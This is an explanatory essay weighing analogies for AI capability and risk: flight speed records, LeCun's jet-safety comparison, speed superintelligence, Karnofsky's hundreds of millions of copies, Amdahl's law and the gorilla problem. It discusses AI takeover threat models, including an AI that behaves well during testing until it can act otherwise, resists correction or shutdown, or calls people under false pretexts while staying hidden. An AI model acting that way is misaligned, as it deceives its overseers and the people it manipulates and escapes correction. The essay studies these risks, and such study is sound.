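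| April 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Piston | 469 mph (755 km/h) |
| November 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Jet | 606 mph (976 km/h) |
| August 1955 | North American F-100C | Jet | 822 mph (1,323 km/h) |
| March 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Jet | 1,132 mph (1,822 km/h) |
| May 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | Jet | 2,070 mph (3,332 km/h) |
| July 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | Jet | 2,193 mph (3,530 km/h) |

AI Impacts, a research group that looks for sudden jumps in the history of technology, measures a jump by how many years it would have taken at the previous rate of progress. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, only one jump represents more than ten years of progress. The record had been rising by an average of 16 mph a year when the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, raised it by 310 mph. That increase would have taken about 19 years at the old rate, but it happened in less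 than seven months. From then until 1965 the record rose by an average of 129 mph a year. That average appears to include the jump, and without it the rate was still about 100 mph a year.

The official air speed record rose only a little faster than usual when jets first entered the list, by about 21 mph a year from 1939 to 1945. The big jump came more than a decade later. The change was more abrupt on land, where AI Impacts (2019) found that the speed record was rising by 1.8 mph a year shortly before the first jet-propelled vehicle and by 164 mph a year soon after.

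Whether a history shows a jump also depends on which data it includes. AI Impacts took its figures from a public list that it had not checked and counted only official records, so it left out two unofficial flights on the list. A German rocket plane secretly reached 624 mph in 1941, faster than the official record of 1945, and another rocket plane, the American Bell X-1, reached 891 mph in 1947. If AI Impacts had counted these flights, the rise in 1956 would have looked less sudden.

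Forecasts based on the trend in speed records would have been first too low and then too high. Projecting the old rate forward from 1955 gives a record of just under 1,000 mph by 1965, less than half the true figure. Projecting the new rate forward from 1965 gives about 3,500 mph by 1976 and about 10,000 mph by now. The SR-71 set the actual 1976 record at 2,193 mph, and it still stands. Air & Space's *The Fastest Jet Flight in History* describes it as the fastest flight ever by a piloted jet, which excludes rocket planes such as the X-15, which reached 4,520 mph in 1967.

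### Why airliners stopped getting faster

Airliner speeds levelled off even earlier. In Idle Words' *Web Design* (2014), Cegłowski traces them from the Junkers G-24 of the 1920s, at 170 km/h, through the DC-3 at 333 and the Stratocruiser at 480, to the Boeing 707, which crossed the Atlantic at nearly 1,000 km/h in the 1950s. Boeing then put its best engineers on a supersonic airliner meant to fly at about 2,900 km/h, and thought of the 747 as a stopgap. The supersonic airliner never entered service, and Boeing's 787, the most advanced passenger aircraft when Cegłowski spoke, flies slightly slower than the 707.

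Part of the explanation is drag, the force of the air against a moving aircraft:

drag = ½ × air density × speed² × drag coefficient × reference area

If an aircraft doubles its speed in air of the same density and its drag coefficient stays the same, drag quadruples. The aircraft then needs four times the energy to cover each mile and eight times the power to maintain its speed. Near the speed of sound, shock waves also raise the drag coefficient. Flying higher, where the air is thinner, reduces drag, but a supersonic aircraft still burns a lot of fuel and needs expensive materials.

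Cegłowski, a programmer rather than an aircraft engineer, gives several other reasons. Supersonic aircraft make a loud boom, and the US Air Force flew them over Oklahoma City for six months before accepting that the noise bothered people. Their exhaust damages the ozone layer. Few passengers needed to cross an ocean in three hours instead of six, so ordinary jets were good enough. Concorde flew passengers at supersonic speed for about 25 years, but the rest of the industry did not follow.

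Some of these limits can change. According to ASME's *Infographic*, NASA expects its experimental X-59 to reach 925 mph without a sonic boom, and the startup Boom Supersonic plans to launch an airliner in 2029.

In the same 2014 talk, Cegłowski predicted that computing would level off as aviation had, and that the internet of 2060 would look recognisably like that of 2014. His best evidence was that processors had become faster for decades until around 2005, when Intel found that a planned 7 GHz chip would give off 150 watts of heat. Intel began putting several slower processors on each chip instead. He thought Intel could probably build a 20 GHz chip, just as Boeing could build an airliner that flew at three times the speed of sound, but that neither company would do so, because most customers didn't need one.

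AI also runs into limits of this kind. Computers need electricity and cooling, larger systems cost more, and developers may run short of good data. But a neural network can spread its calculations over thousands of chips, so the speed limit of a single chip matters less than it did for older software. Demand is different too. A supersonic flight saves a passenger only three hours on a six-hour ocean crossing, while a company whose AI can do half of a job may gain a great deal from one that can do all of it. Nobody has an equation, like the one for drag, that gives the resources needed to double an AI's general ability.

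The public's lack of interest in speed also didn't stop governments from building faster planes. The SR-71 flew for decades at more than three times the speed of sound, while passengers flew at less than a third of that speed. Similarly, a single government or company could build a much more capable AI if it thought the result was worth the price, even if most people were content with what they had.

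AI test results so far show no pause like the long one in speed records after 1976. In 2025 and 2026, leading systems got nearly everything right on several difficult benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, within months or little more than a year of the benchmarks' release. These results are hard to compare with speed records because, unlike speeds, test scores have a maximum. Once a system is close to it, the test can no longer show whether progress has slowed or how much better the next system is. A benchmark also measures performance under set conditions, as a record run does, rather than in everyday service. The SR-71 set its record on a straight course over a desert air base, and no airline ever offered that speed to passengers.

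### LeCun and the safety of jets

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, uses the jet to reassure people about AI. In June 2023, TechSpot reported that LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had told the BBC that worrying about the safety of human-level AI was like asking someone in 1930 "how are you going to make a turbo-jet safe" before turbojets existed. "Turbo jets were eventually made incredibly reliable and safe," he added. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* contains another version of the comparison, which gives the year as 1920.

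The history is broadly right. The British engineer Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930, but nobody ran one until 1937. No one in 1930 could have known in detail how the blades of a jet turbine would crack. But aircraft safety rules already existed when jets arrived, because the United States had been certifying aircraft under a law passed in 1926.

LeCun had earlier used a car to make a similar argument. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a half-joking post in which he wrote that robots could take over the world only after many stupid engineering mistakes, like building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody could turn off. In 2023 he argued more briefly that if people realise something isn't safe, they don't build it. He also dismissed the idea of an AI takeover as a projection of human nature onto machines.

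LeCun set out his position more fully in a July 2025 interview with Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic, which appears in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). He had no doubt that machines would one day match or surpass people in nearly every field, possibly within a decade, but he did not think today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots, would be enough to get there. He expected progress in steps, with machines reaching the level of a rat or a cat before that of a person, so engineers would have time to learn. They would give each machine an objective and guardrails it could not break, which would make it "safe by construction". He admitted that choosing the right objectives and guardrails was "not a solved problem".

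LeCun also said that some AI system was about as likely to do something dangerous to at least some people as one's next jetliner was to blow up. Thompson replied that aviation is one of the most heavily regulated industries in the world, while AI had little or no regulation. LeCun answered that medical and driving systems already have to pass tests and win government approval, and that chatbots don't because the risk from them is tiny. This answer doesn't justify his estimate, because jetliners became safe through decades of testing, accidents and repairs, and he was applying their safety record to machines that nobody had yet designed.

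A passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker in Hell* compares AI alignment, the work of making an AI pursue the aims its makers intend, to aviation safety, which has no grand theory of why aircraft crash. When metal fatigue in an engine causes a crash, regulators require engine inspections, and then everyone moves on to the next problem.

The Comet, the first jet airliner, is a good example. Two of them broke up in the air within three months in 1954. Investigators put another Comet's fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure until the metal split, and designers of later airliners used what they had learned. The crashes killed everyone aboard, but the investigators were unharmed, the other Comets were grounded, and the wreckage stayed where it was. Failures of this size are also common in AI, and LeCun's comparison works well for a faulty driving system or a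 misread X-ray.

Learning from accidents works less well for a takeover, which by definition people can't reverse, because nobody would be in a position to investigate it afterwards. Cegłowski opens his Idle Words talk on superintelligence with a closer precedent. Before the first atomic test in 1945, someone asked whether the explosion might fuse the nitrogen in the air and set the whole atmosphere on fire. The physicists at Los Alamos could not learn the answer by trial and error, so they calculated it beforehand and found a satisfactory margin of safety. They could trust the result because they understood the relevant physics fairly well. Nobody understands AI systems that thoroughly, so developers would have a much harder time getting an answer in advance.

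LeCun's best reply is that progress will be gradual. If systems at the level of a rat or a cat fail in small ways first, engineers can correct the design before anything more powerful exists. This works only if the early failures resemble the later ones. With aircraft they normally do, partly because a cracked turbine blade doesn't change when someone inspects it. An AI that could recognise a test and had a reason to pass it might behave well through years of testing, until it was in a position to do otherwise, and many copies could then fail at once.

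An aircraft doesn't resist repair, either. LeCun's guardrails are meant to keep an AI from resisting it, and if they worked, the comparison with jets would be fair. But he calls them the unsolved part of his plan, so he can't use the safety record of jets as evidence that they will work.

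## What advantage would come from thinking faster and in many copies?

An aircraft 27 times as fast as a bird does little more than shorten journeys, but a mind 27 times as fast as ours would finish any thinking task sooner, including the design of faster minds. Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a system that can do whatever a human mind can do, but much faster. Such a system would have this advantage even if it never had an idea that a person couldn't have had.

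Bostrom's simplest example of a faster mind is a whole brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes his description. At 10,000 times human speed, the emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Bostrom also imagines the emulation watching a dropped teacup fall. A fall of one metre takes about 0.45 seconds, which at 10,000 times human speed would seem like an hour and a quarter, rather than the several hours he gives. The emulation would still have time to order a new cup, as he suggests, but the delivery would be no faster, and it couldn't catch the old cup with an arm that moved at ordinary speed.

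### The alien message and the train platform

In Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, humans are the faster thinkers. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten or dim by a factor of 256, one star per second, in a sequence that people read as binary digits. The flickering stops after a month and a half and 4,194,304 digits. The digits form a grid, and physicists come to suspect it is a picture of a space with more dimensions than ours. A second picture arrives ten years later, then a third, and by the fifth the physicists can predict what they will see.

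Thousands of years later, people realise they are watching a film of tentacled creatures trying to teach them the word "rock". They conclude that their universe is a simulation on the creatures' computer, and that the creatures are not very bright. They pretend to be stupid too, talk their way onto the creatures' internet and trick someone into mixing vials that arrive in the post. The vials produce microscopic machines that finally let humans act at a reasonable speed. All this takes three days for the creatures and half a billion years for humanity.

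Those figures imply that the humans think about sixty billion times faster than the creatures, so the story is not an estimate of what computers could do. Yudkowsky says its moral is that people learn far less from what they observe than they could. Each new binary digit can at best halve the total probability of the remaining hypotheses, so twenty well-chosen digits could single out one hypothesis in a million. He claims that an ideal reasoner connected to a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. If he is even partly right, a mind that used evidence better could also learn faster, because it would need fewer observations and spend less time waiting for them.

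The theoretical limit assumes unlimited computing power, however, and Yudkowsky himself would bet that not even a superintelligence will come close to it. Critics of the story add that nobody could work out how a species reproduces from a film of one member touching a rock, because far too many explanations would fit the film. The humans in the story also have a whole universe to compute and experiment in, while an AI has only the hardware that people give it. And the creatures seem never to have dealt with anything like humans, whereas the developers of a superintelligence would have handled many weaker systems first.

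The AI researcher Andrew Critch uses video to illustrate how much faster than humans AI could be. In *slow motion videos as ai risk intuition pumps*, he complains that when he tells people one story of how AI could go wrong, they think of a way to prevent that particular failure and stop worrying. He therefore starts with a slow-motion video of a train pulling into a station, in which the people on the platform look almost like statues. Then he asks his listener to imagine a year in which AI systems all over the world make decisions ten million times faster than humans, who would seem to them like plants or rocks. Critch had tried the argument on about 30 people, showing half of them the video, and thought that those who saw it spent much longer coming up with their own ideas about what could go wrong. He judged the results himself, in conversation, so they show at most that the video makes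 an impression.

A reader calculated that the video appears to slow events by a factor of only 26, because the camera took 1,300 frames per second and the film plays at 50. At ten million times human speed, one second on the platform would feel like 116 days.

### Where the factor of ten million comes from

The figure of ten million is a ratio of component speeds. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* quotes Bostrom as saying that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second (200 Hz), while a modern microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second (2 GHz), or ten million times as fast. A thought takes many spikes or cycles, so we can't use this ratio to compare thinking speeds until we know how many of each it takes.

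The brain needs few sequential steps because its nearly 100 billion neurons work in parallel. Bostrom notes that anything it does in under a second can involve little more than a hundred steps in sequence, while a computer takes far more. A person speaking at 150 words a minute produces a word every 0.4 seconds, during which a neuron can fire at most 80 times. A leading language model writes about 60 words a second, and at that rate a 2 GHz processor goes through 33 million cycles per word. The processor cycles ten million times as fast as a neuron can fire, but it goes through about 400,000 times as many cycles per word as a neuron can fire in the time a person takes to say one, so the model is 24 times as fast as the speaker.

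Future machines might use their cycles better. In *How smart could a superintelligence get*, a page that accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine a digital brain whose transistors must switch 1,000 times in a row to do the work of one neural spike. Since transistors can switch about ten million times as often as neurons fire, the digital brain would still think 10,000 times as fast as a person. They offer this as an illustration of what physics allows, not as a prediction. They leave out the work of deciding whether a neuron should fire, though they would be surprised if that took many more than a thousand sequential steps.

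Several of Critch's readers thought a ten-million-fold speed advantage was unachievable in practice. One pointed out that running a whole brain produces heat, which must be removed. Another expected the hardware for advanced AI to become more like the brain and so lose much of its advantage in clock speed. One of the doubters found a hundredfold advantage plausible and thought the argument would mostly still hold at that figure.

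Electronic signals also travel faster than nerve impulses, at up to 300 million metres a second, while nerve impulses reach 120 at most. According to Bostrom, a brain in which any two parts can exchange signals within a hundredth of a second can't be much bigger than a tenth of a cubic metre, while an electronic system could be as large as a dwarf planet. A computer can therefore grow far beyond the size at which a brain would become too slow to work as a single unit.

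### The speed of current models

Language models read and write in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* lists the output speeds of more than 250 models, and the table below converts its October 2026 figures into words per minute. For people, *How many words do we read per minute* (Brysbaert, 2024) combines 190 studies of reading speed, and *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) gives the usual ranges for speech and skilled typing.

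| Activity | Words per minute |
|---|---|
| Skilled typing | 40–80 |
| Speech | 125–175 |
| Silent reading, non-fiction | 238 |
| GPT-6 Astra, writing at its highest setting | about 3,600 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, writing at its high setting | about 3,700 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, writing at its highest setting | about 4,400 |
| Celeris-1, the fastest model listed | about 75,000 |

The three leading models therefore write about 15 to 18 times as fast as people read, and 45 to 110 times as fast as people type. That is close to what Critch's video shows, and far below ten million times. Faster models also aren't always more capable. The second-fastest model, K2 Horizon 375B, scores 18 on Artificial Analysis' intelligence index, while the leaders score 57 to 59.

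A model that writes quickly doesn't always answer quickly, because the best models work through a problem before they reply. At its lowest setting, Claude Opus 5.5 began its answer after about 5 seconds and scored 35 on the index. At higher settings, it scored 52 after 31 seconds and 57 after two minutes. The highest setting took almost eleven minutes and scored 58. Faster hardware could shorten that wait, or a developer could keep the wait the same and use the extra speed to produce better answers.

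### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argues that AIs could defeat humanity without being faster or cleverer than people, if there were enough of them. His 2022 essay "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined" relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running it. Suppose that a developer trains the first AI able to do any job that a person can do remotely, and then uses the same amount of computation to run copies:

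copies running for a year = operations used in training ÷ (operations per copy per second × seconds in a year)

Karnofsky took his inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra that compared AI systems with the brain. He assumed that training, in about 2036, would take 10³⁰ operations and that each copy would need 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so with as much computation as training took, the developer could run some 300 million copies for a year. That is between 5 and 10% of the world's working-age population, and over a hundred times the size of the United States armed forces, including reserves. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and could look for ways to run more copies on each one.

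The result depends heavily on uncertain inputs. If each copy needed ten times the computation, which was the report's central estimate, there would be 30 million copies. But Karnofsky notes that using the report's central estimates throughout would strengthen his case. One reader objected that a developer who had spent 99% of its budget on training could afford to run hardly any copies. Karnofsky replied that once a model had proved so valuable, investors would probably pay at least as much again to run it, and that the cost of computing would keep falling.

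He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the copies work together against humanity. Bostrom gives some reasons they could work together well. Copies of one program might all share a goal, which no large group of people does, and a billion of them could pool everything they had learned in the previous hour. But we can't tell from the number of copies whether they would turn on people.

A hundred copies of a mind are not equal to one mind that is a hundred times as fast, even if they cooperate perfectly. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to Bostrom's chapter on this subject, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. One person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one would. A group has to divide the task and spend time communicating. Human groups partly make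 up for this because their members know different things. Identical copies would lack this advantage unless somebody gave them different training or instructions.

Science offers some evidence about what extra minds add, but readers of the guide disagreed about how to interpret it. One counted major discoveries on four lists and found that discoveries per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists probably rose by about as much, so total output hardly changed. He blamed the scientific community's limited capacity to notice and absorb new work. Others thought earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. A physicist who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, recalled that the first experiments were simple and won a Nobel Prize, but that by then a publishable result required stacking several perfect layers, which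 was extremely difficult.

Copies that shared memories might avoid the first of these problems, but they would face the second. The lists may also mislead, because people tend to pick out a few great discoveries from any period, however much work supported them. The physicist very much doubted that science would progress as fast today if it shrank to its size in the 1700s.

### What faster thinking leaves unchanged

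In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. The same reasoning applies to thinking. Let p be the share of a job's time that goes on thinking, and suppose that thinking becomes s times faster. The thinking now takes p/s of the original time, and everything else still takes 1 − p:

total speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

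The table gives the total speed-up for several values of each.

| Share of the job that is thinking | Thinking 20 times as fast | 100 times | 10,000 times | 10 million times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 99% | 17 | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 20 | 91 | 909 | 1,000 |

If thinking takes up a fraction p of the time a job requires, faster thinking can't speed up the whole job by more than a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − p). For a job that is 90% thinking, a mind ten million times as fast as ours would finish only slightly sooner than one a hundred times as fast. The argument about clock speeds therefore matters less than it seems to, and most of the disagreement should be about p.

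Amdahl's law also limits how much extra copies can speed up a project. If the copies can divide 95% of the work among themselves, even 300 million of them can't finish it more than 20 times faster than one copy could. But the limit applies to a single project, and the copies could work on millions of projects at once.

Proving a theorem is almost entirely thinking, and so is looking for a flaw in software, since a computer can test each guess immediately. Chip design also involves a lot of thinking, but the designer then has to wait for a factory to make the chip. Thinking faster would do little to shorten a drug trial or a growing season, because researchers must wait to see what happens to the patients and farmers must wait for crops to grow.

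Physical movement also limits how fast an AI could act. One of Critch's readers considered a military drone that normally waits for a human to approve each shot. An AI in control could remove that wait, but the drone would still have to fly to its target. Making it fly 100 times as fast would take 10,000 times the energy, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, and no existing drone could withstand moving that fast.

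Persuasion also has a low p, because the other person has to take part. A leading model needs about 3 seconds to write a 200-word message. The recipient needs 50 seconds to read it and another minute to type a 40-word answer at 40 words a minute. An infinitely fast model would save only 3 of those 113 seconds. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people take in about a billion bits per second through their senses but act on only about 10. Others dispute that low figure. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) gives 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and about 39 for speech, with little variation across 17 languages. On either estimate, no AI could get a person to absorb an argument a hundred times faster.

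An AI could, however, talk to thousands of people at once. Another of Critch's readers imagined it ringing each of them under a different pretext and moving on whenever someone refused. It could check facts between sentences and would never make a mistake through tiredness or haste. A third added that an AI that could do a thousand jobs at once would have the money to set up companies and hire staff for physical work. The sceptic who had raised physical bottlenecks agreed that this was a real advantage over humans, but thought that a plan for a world-ending revolt still depended on too many people. The plan would also give those people many chances to notice it, and an AI that had to stay hidden could not use all its speed.

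Amdahl's formula treats p as fixed, but a very fast thinker would have a strong reason to change it. If a job was 90% thinking and the thinking became a hundred times faster, the other steps would take up 92% of the remaining time, so shortening them would save the most time. Sometimes calculation can replace an experiment, as it did before the first atomic test. Better reasoning may also extract more from each experiment, as *That Alien Message* argues. Many experiments can run side by side, and robots could work through the night. The writer Kevin Kelly, whose objection appears in *Superintelligence 6*, still expects slower processes to hold up faster thought before long. He is surely right that some waiting would remain, but how much depends on the field and probably can't be predicted from the thinker's speed.

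### Working speed in 2026

Programming should be among the first kinds of work to show large gains, because code is text that a computer can test. Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, has described an AI-assisted port (a rewrite of a program for a different language or system) of 535,496 lines in 11 days. If a line averages ten tokens, one model writing 80 tokens a second could produce that much text in under 19 hours. Writing speed therefore did not limit the port, even if only one copy was working, and the other ten days presumably went on planning, testing and correcting.

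At Brysbaert's rate for non-fiction, one person would need about 280 hours, or seven working weeks, to read every line of the resulting code once, and code is harder to follow than prose. When a tool writes code faster but reviewers read no faster, more code waits for review. He and colleagues identified code review as a bottleneck in 2026.

Anthropic's figures show a similar contrast between a single task and a whole organisation. In one of its tests, a model has to speed up the code that trains another model. Anthropic reports that the best result rose from about 3 times the original speed to about 52 times within a year. These figures measure the speed of the code, not the pace of research. In September 2026 Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in the pace of its research as a whole. By Amdahl's law, if AI had made part of that research instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, a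 total speed-up below 2 would mean that this part had taken less than half of the researchers' time. AI may equally have sped up a larger part by a modest amount. But faster training code also shortens the wait for experiments, so such gains could raise the limit on the overall speed-up.

A company can choose to skip human review, unlike a drug trial or a harvest. A reader of *slow motion videos as ai risk intuition pumps* observed that AIs that can work around slow humans, and humans who delegate more decisions to AIs, will have an advantage over those that don't. Without review, their work would go faster, but mistakes and anything an AI had inserted on purpose would be more likely to get through.

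## Does human dominance over other animals show what intelligence can do?

A human neuron fires at roughly the same speed as a gorilla's, so humans did not gain power over gorillas by thinking millions of times faster. Bostrom's comparison between the fate of gorillas and our own relies on a difference in ability rather than speed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls it "the gorilla problem" in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In a passage quoted in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), Russell writes that about ten million years ago the ancestors of the gorilla accidentally created the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". In an interview published by the NZ Herald, he summed up what he took to be Turing's view as "Intelligence is power. Power is control."

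### The argument in steps

1. Humans decide what happens to gorillas, and gorillas have almost no say in what happens to humans.
2. Humans have this control because they are more intelligent.
3. The difference in brains that made them more intelligent was modest.
4. People may build an AI that exceeds them by at least as much as they exceed gorillas.
5. Such an AI would therefore decide what happens to humans.

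The third step makes the fourth easier to believe. Campanella (2024) notes that the two species share almost 98% of their genes. A human brain weighs about 1.3 kg and a gorilla's about 0.5 kg. In a 2015 talk, Bostrom argued that the differences between our minds and those of other apes can't be very complicated, because only about 250,000 generations have passed since our last common ancestor.

The gorilla problem supports a conclusion about control, which need not mean harm. There are more mountain gorillas now than in the 1980s, largely because people chose to protect them. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* describes a disaster only if the system also has a goal that almost every human would reject and resists being corrected or shut down. The gorilla problem doesn't show that an AI system would meet either condition.

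The first step is broadly true, although rats and mosquitoes do well in cities where people don't want them. The second is much less certain. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls the argument "suggestive, but far from airtight", and points out that chimpanzees are far more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Katja Grace of AI Impacts similarly notes that elephants do not rule gnats.

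A defender of the analogy can answer that intelligence brings control only above some threshold, which humans have crossed and chimpanzees haven't. That is plausible, but it means a gap in intelligence isn't enough to give control. An AI somewhat cleverer than people might have no more control over us than chimpanzees have over mice. We need to know what humans have that chimpanzees lack.

### Franklin's men and the Netsilik

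Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution at Harvard, thinks culture explains human success. In *The Secret of Our Success*, a lecture that shares its title with his book, Henrich (2016) says the secret is "not our intelligence". He told CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, that people can live in so many environments because of their unique ability to learn from others. Much of his evidence comes from explorers who got stuck in places where other people were living comfortably.

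Sir John Franklin left Britain in 1845 to look for the North West Passage. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) describes his expedition as the best equipped in the history of British polar exploration, with two ships, a large library and food for three years. In 1846 ice trapped the ships at King William Island, in what is now northern Canada. When food ran short, the men set off on foot. Franklin and all 128 of his officers and crew died, most of them from starvation and scurvy, perhaps made worse by lead from their food tins.

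The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived on the island for almost a thousand years. Their name for its main harbour means "lots of fat". Living there took an enormous amount of knowledge. Winter temperatures average between −25 °C and −35 °C, so they made parkas from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness, and sewed them with sinew, using needles that made holes narrower than the thread. There are no trees, so they burned seal fat in stone lamps with moss wicks. To catch a seal, a hunter found a breathing hole under the snow, smelled it to check that a seal still used it, and felt its shape with a curved piece of antler. He then laid a bit of down over the opening and stood still, sometimes for hours, until the down moved, and then struck.

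Franklin's men were presumably as intelligent as the Netsilik, but they failed to work all this out in the two years they had. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903 and asked the Netsilik to teach him. He and his crew survived and became the first to sail through the passage.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to Franklin, who had more than a hundred men to feed, compared with Amundsen's six companions, in a place where the Inuit lived in small groups. Even skilled hunters might have gone hungry in a party of that size.

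The Polar Inuit of Greenland are better evidence, because they had lived in the Arctic all their lives. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older and more knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. Afterwards the group had no kayaks, bows or leisters (three-pronged fishing spears). They remembered these tools, but for about forty years nobody could work out how to make them, though the streams were full of fish and the population was shrinking. Around 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population grew.

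People can also follow a good method without knowing why it works. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills were stranded at Cooper's Creek in Australia. According to BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?*, the Yandruwandha gave them cakes made from a fern called nardoo, which contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha made it safe by grinding, soaking and heating it, although they had never heard of vitamins. The explorers had watched people prepare it, but they copied the method badly, and both died.

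Henrich and his colleague Michael Muthukrishna tested in a laboratory how the number of people someone can learn from affects skill. They asked volunteers to copy a picture with a complicated image-editing program. Each volunteer left the finished work and up to two pages of advice for the next group. In later groups, some volunteers could learn from one predecessor and others from five. By the tenth group, every volunteer with five teachers was more skilled than every volunteer with one. When the researchers began with experts instead, having more teachers slowed the loss of skill.

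Our species' history also fits Henrich's explanation. Fossils show that people had brains about as large as ours some 300,000 years ago. Yet 100,000 years ago humans were still fairly rare and, though clever, controlled very little. Boyd and colleagues date the great expansion out of Africa to between 50,000 and 60,000 years ago, and it took until 5,000 years ago for humans to reach nearly every habitat on land. Hanson gave culture a similar role in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, arguing that humans pulled ahead once they could share innovations and build on them.

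### Alice, Bob and the Manhattan Project

If Henrich is right, a machine merely cleverer than a person may not be very powerful. Grace (2022) illustrates this in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* by comparing Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can have drinks brought to him from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from the intelligence of everyone who lived between them, and from banks, phones and other ways of working with strangers. Grace writes that human-level intelligence on its own gets you a "piece of rope after millions of lifetimes."

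Grace doubts that intelligence is decisive even among people who share a stock of knowledge. People with an IQ of 130 apparently earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. She uses chess to argue that people differ enough in ability for such figures to be informative. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 Elo points apart, while guesses at the gap between an amateur and someone moving at random run from 400 to 2,800. But income is a poor measure of what intelligence can do, because it reflects a person's share of what a society produces. A scientist whose discovery saves millions of lives may earn an ordinary salary.

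Grace's strongest example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people of the century. Expecting an AI slightly cleverer than a person to invent better weapons than a country can therefore confuses one person's abilities with a society's. Grace allows for exceptions where success depends on the ablest few. If no mathematician can solve a certain problem, all mathematicians together can't solve it either, so the first AI to solve it has outperformed the whole profession.

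Bob also gets his power by taking part in society, where he can earn money, sign contracts and vote. An AI might have none of these rights, and its owners might keep whatever it earned. Grace concludes that AIs around human level would probably not destroy the world immediately, and would gain power less easily than people imagine.

This is a good argument against expecting one such machine to take over. It is weaker against Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies, which might together do the work of a society. Grace recognises this, and thinks that AIs with slightly more total ability than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while AIs as capable as a million modern civilisations probably could. She says that where the danger begins between those two is an empirical question.

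### Culture needs a certain kind of mind

Franklin's men had the same kind of brain as the Netsilik but lacked their knowledge. Comparing the two groups can therefore show that knowledge matters, but it can't rule out that brains matter too. To test that, we would have to give an animal with a different brain the same chance to learn.

In 1931 the psychologist Winthrop Kellogg and his wife Luella began raising a chimpanzee called Gua alongside their baby son. In nine months she learned to use a spoon but not to say a word. Chimpanzees' throats are badly suited to speech, so later researchers taught other chimpanzees to sign. The best known, Washoe, learned more than a hundred signs, far fewer than a small child learns without lessons. These chimpanzees had access to human culture because they lived among people, but they could absorb only a little of it.

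The capacity for culture is itself a mental difference between humans and other animals, and researchers on Henrich's side of the debate largely accept this. Boyd and colleagues think the average person is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee at planning, reasoning about causes and understanding other minds. They deny only that this is enough to explain human success. Henrich also observes that people become much cleverer between the ages of two and a half and twenty-five, while apes don't, which suggests that much of what we call adult intelligence is learned.

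The disagreement is about how much individual reasoning contributes compared with culture. Pinker (2010), in *The cognitive niche*, gives reasoning a larger part. He argues that people devise tools, traps and poisons by reasoning about cause and effect, then test and improve them within a lifetime. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, compared the two influences in a computer game in which people and simple programs built virtual objects. Human reasoning was important for producing innovations, but groups made more complex objects than any isolated person could in the same time. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* describes how fairly weak intelligence, applied by a whole population over generations, produces things that no single genius could invent.

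The second step of the gorilla argument can be repaired accordingly. Humans control gorillas because human minds let people gather knowledge over many generations and act on it together. An AI trained on human writing would not have to repeat those generations. It would start with much of what Bob has and Alice lacked. Grace's best guess is that AIs will be better than people both at drawing information from this accumulated knowledge and at coordinating, so she thinks her objection may make little difference to the outcome.

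Some knowledge would be harder to get. Burke and Wills had watched people prepare nardoo and still got it wrong, and a written description might have left out the same details. Grace mentions factories, whose machines are the result of work that even their owners may not be able to explain. An AI could presumably learn such things by working in factories, if people let it.

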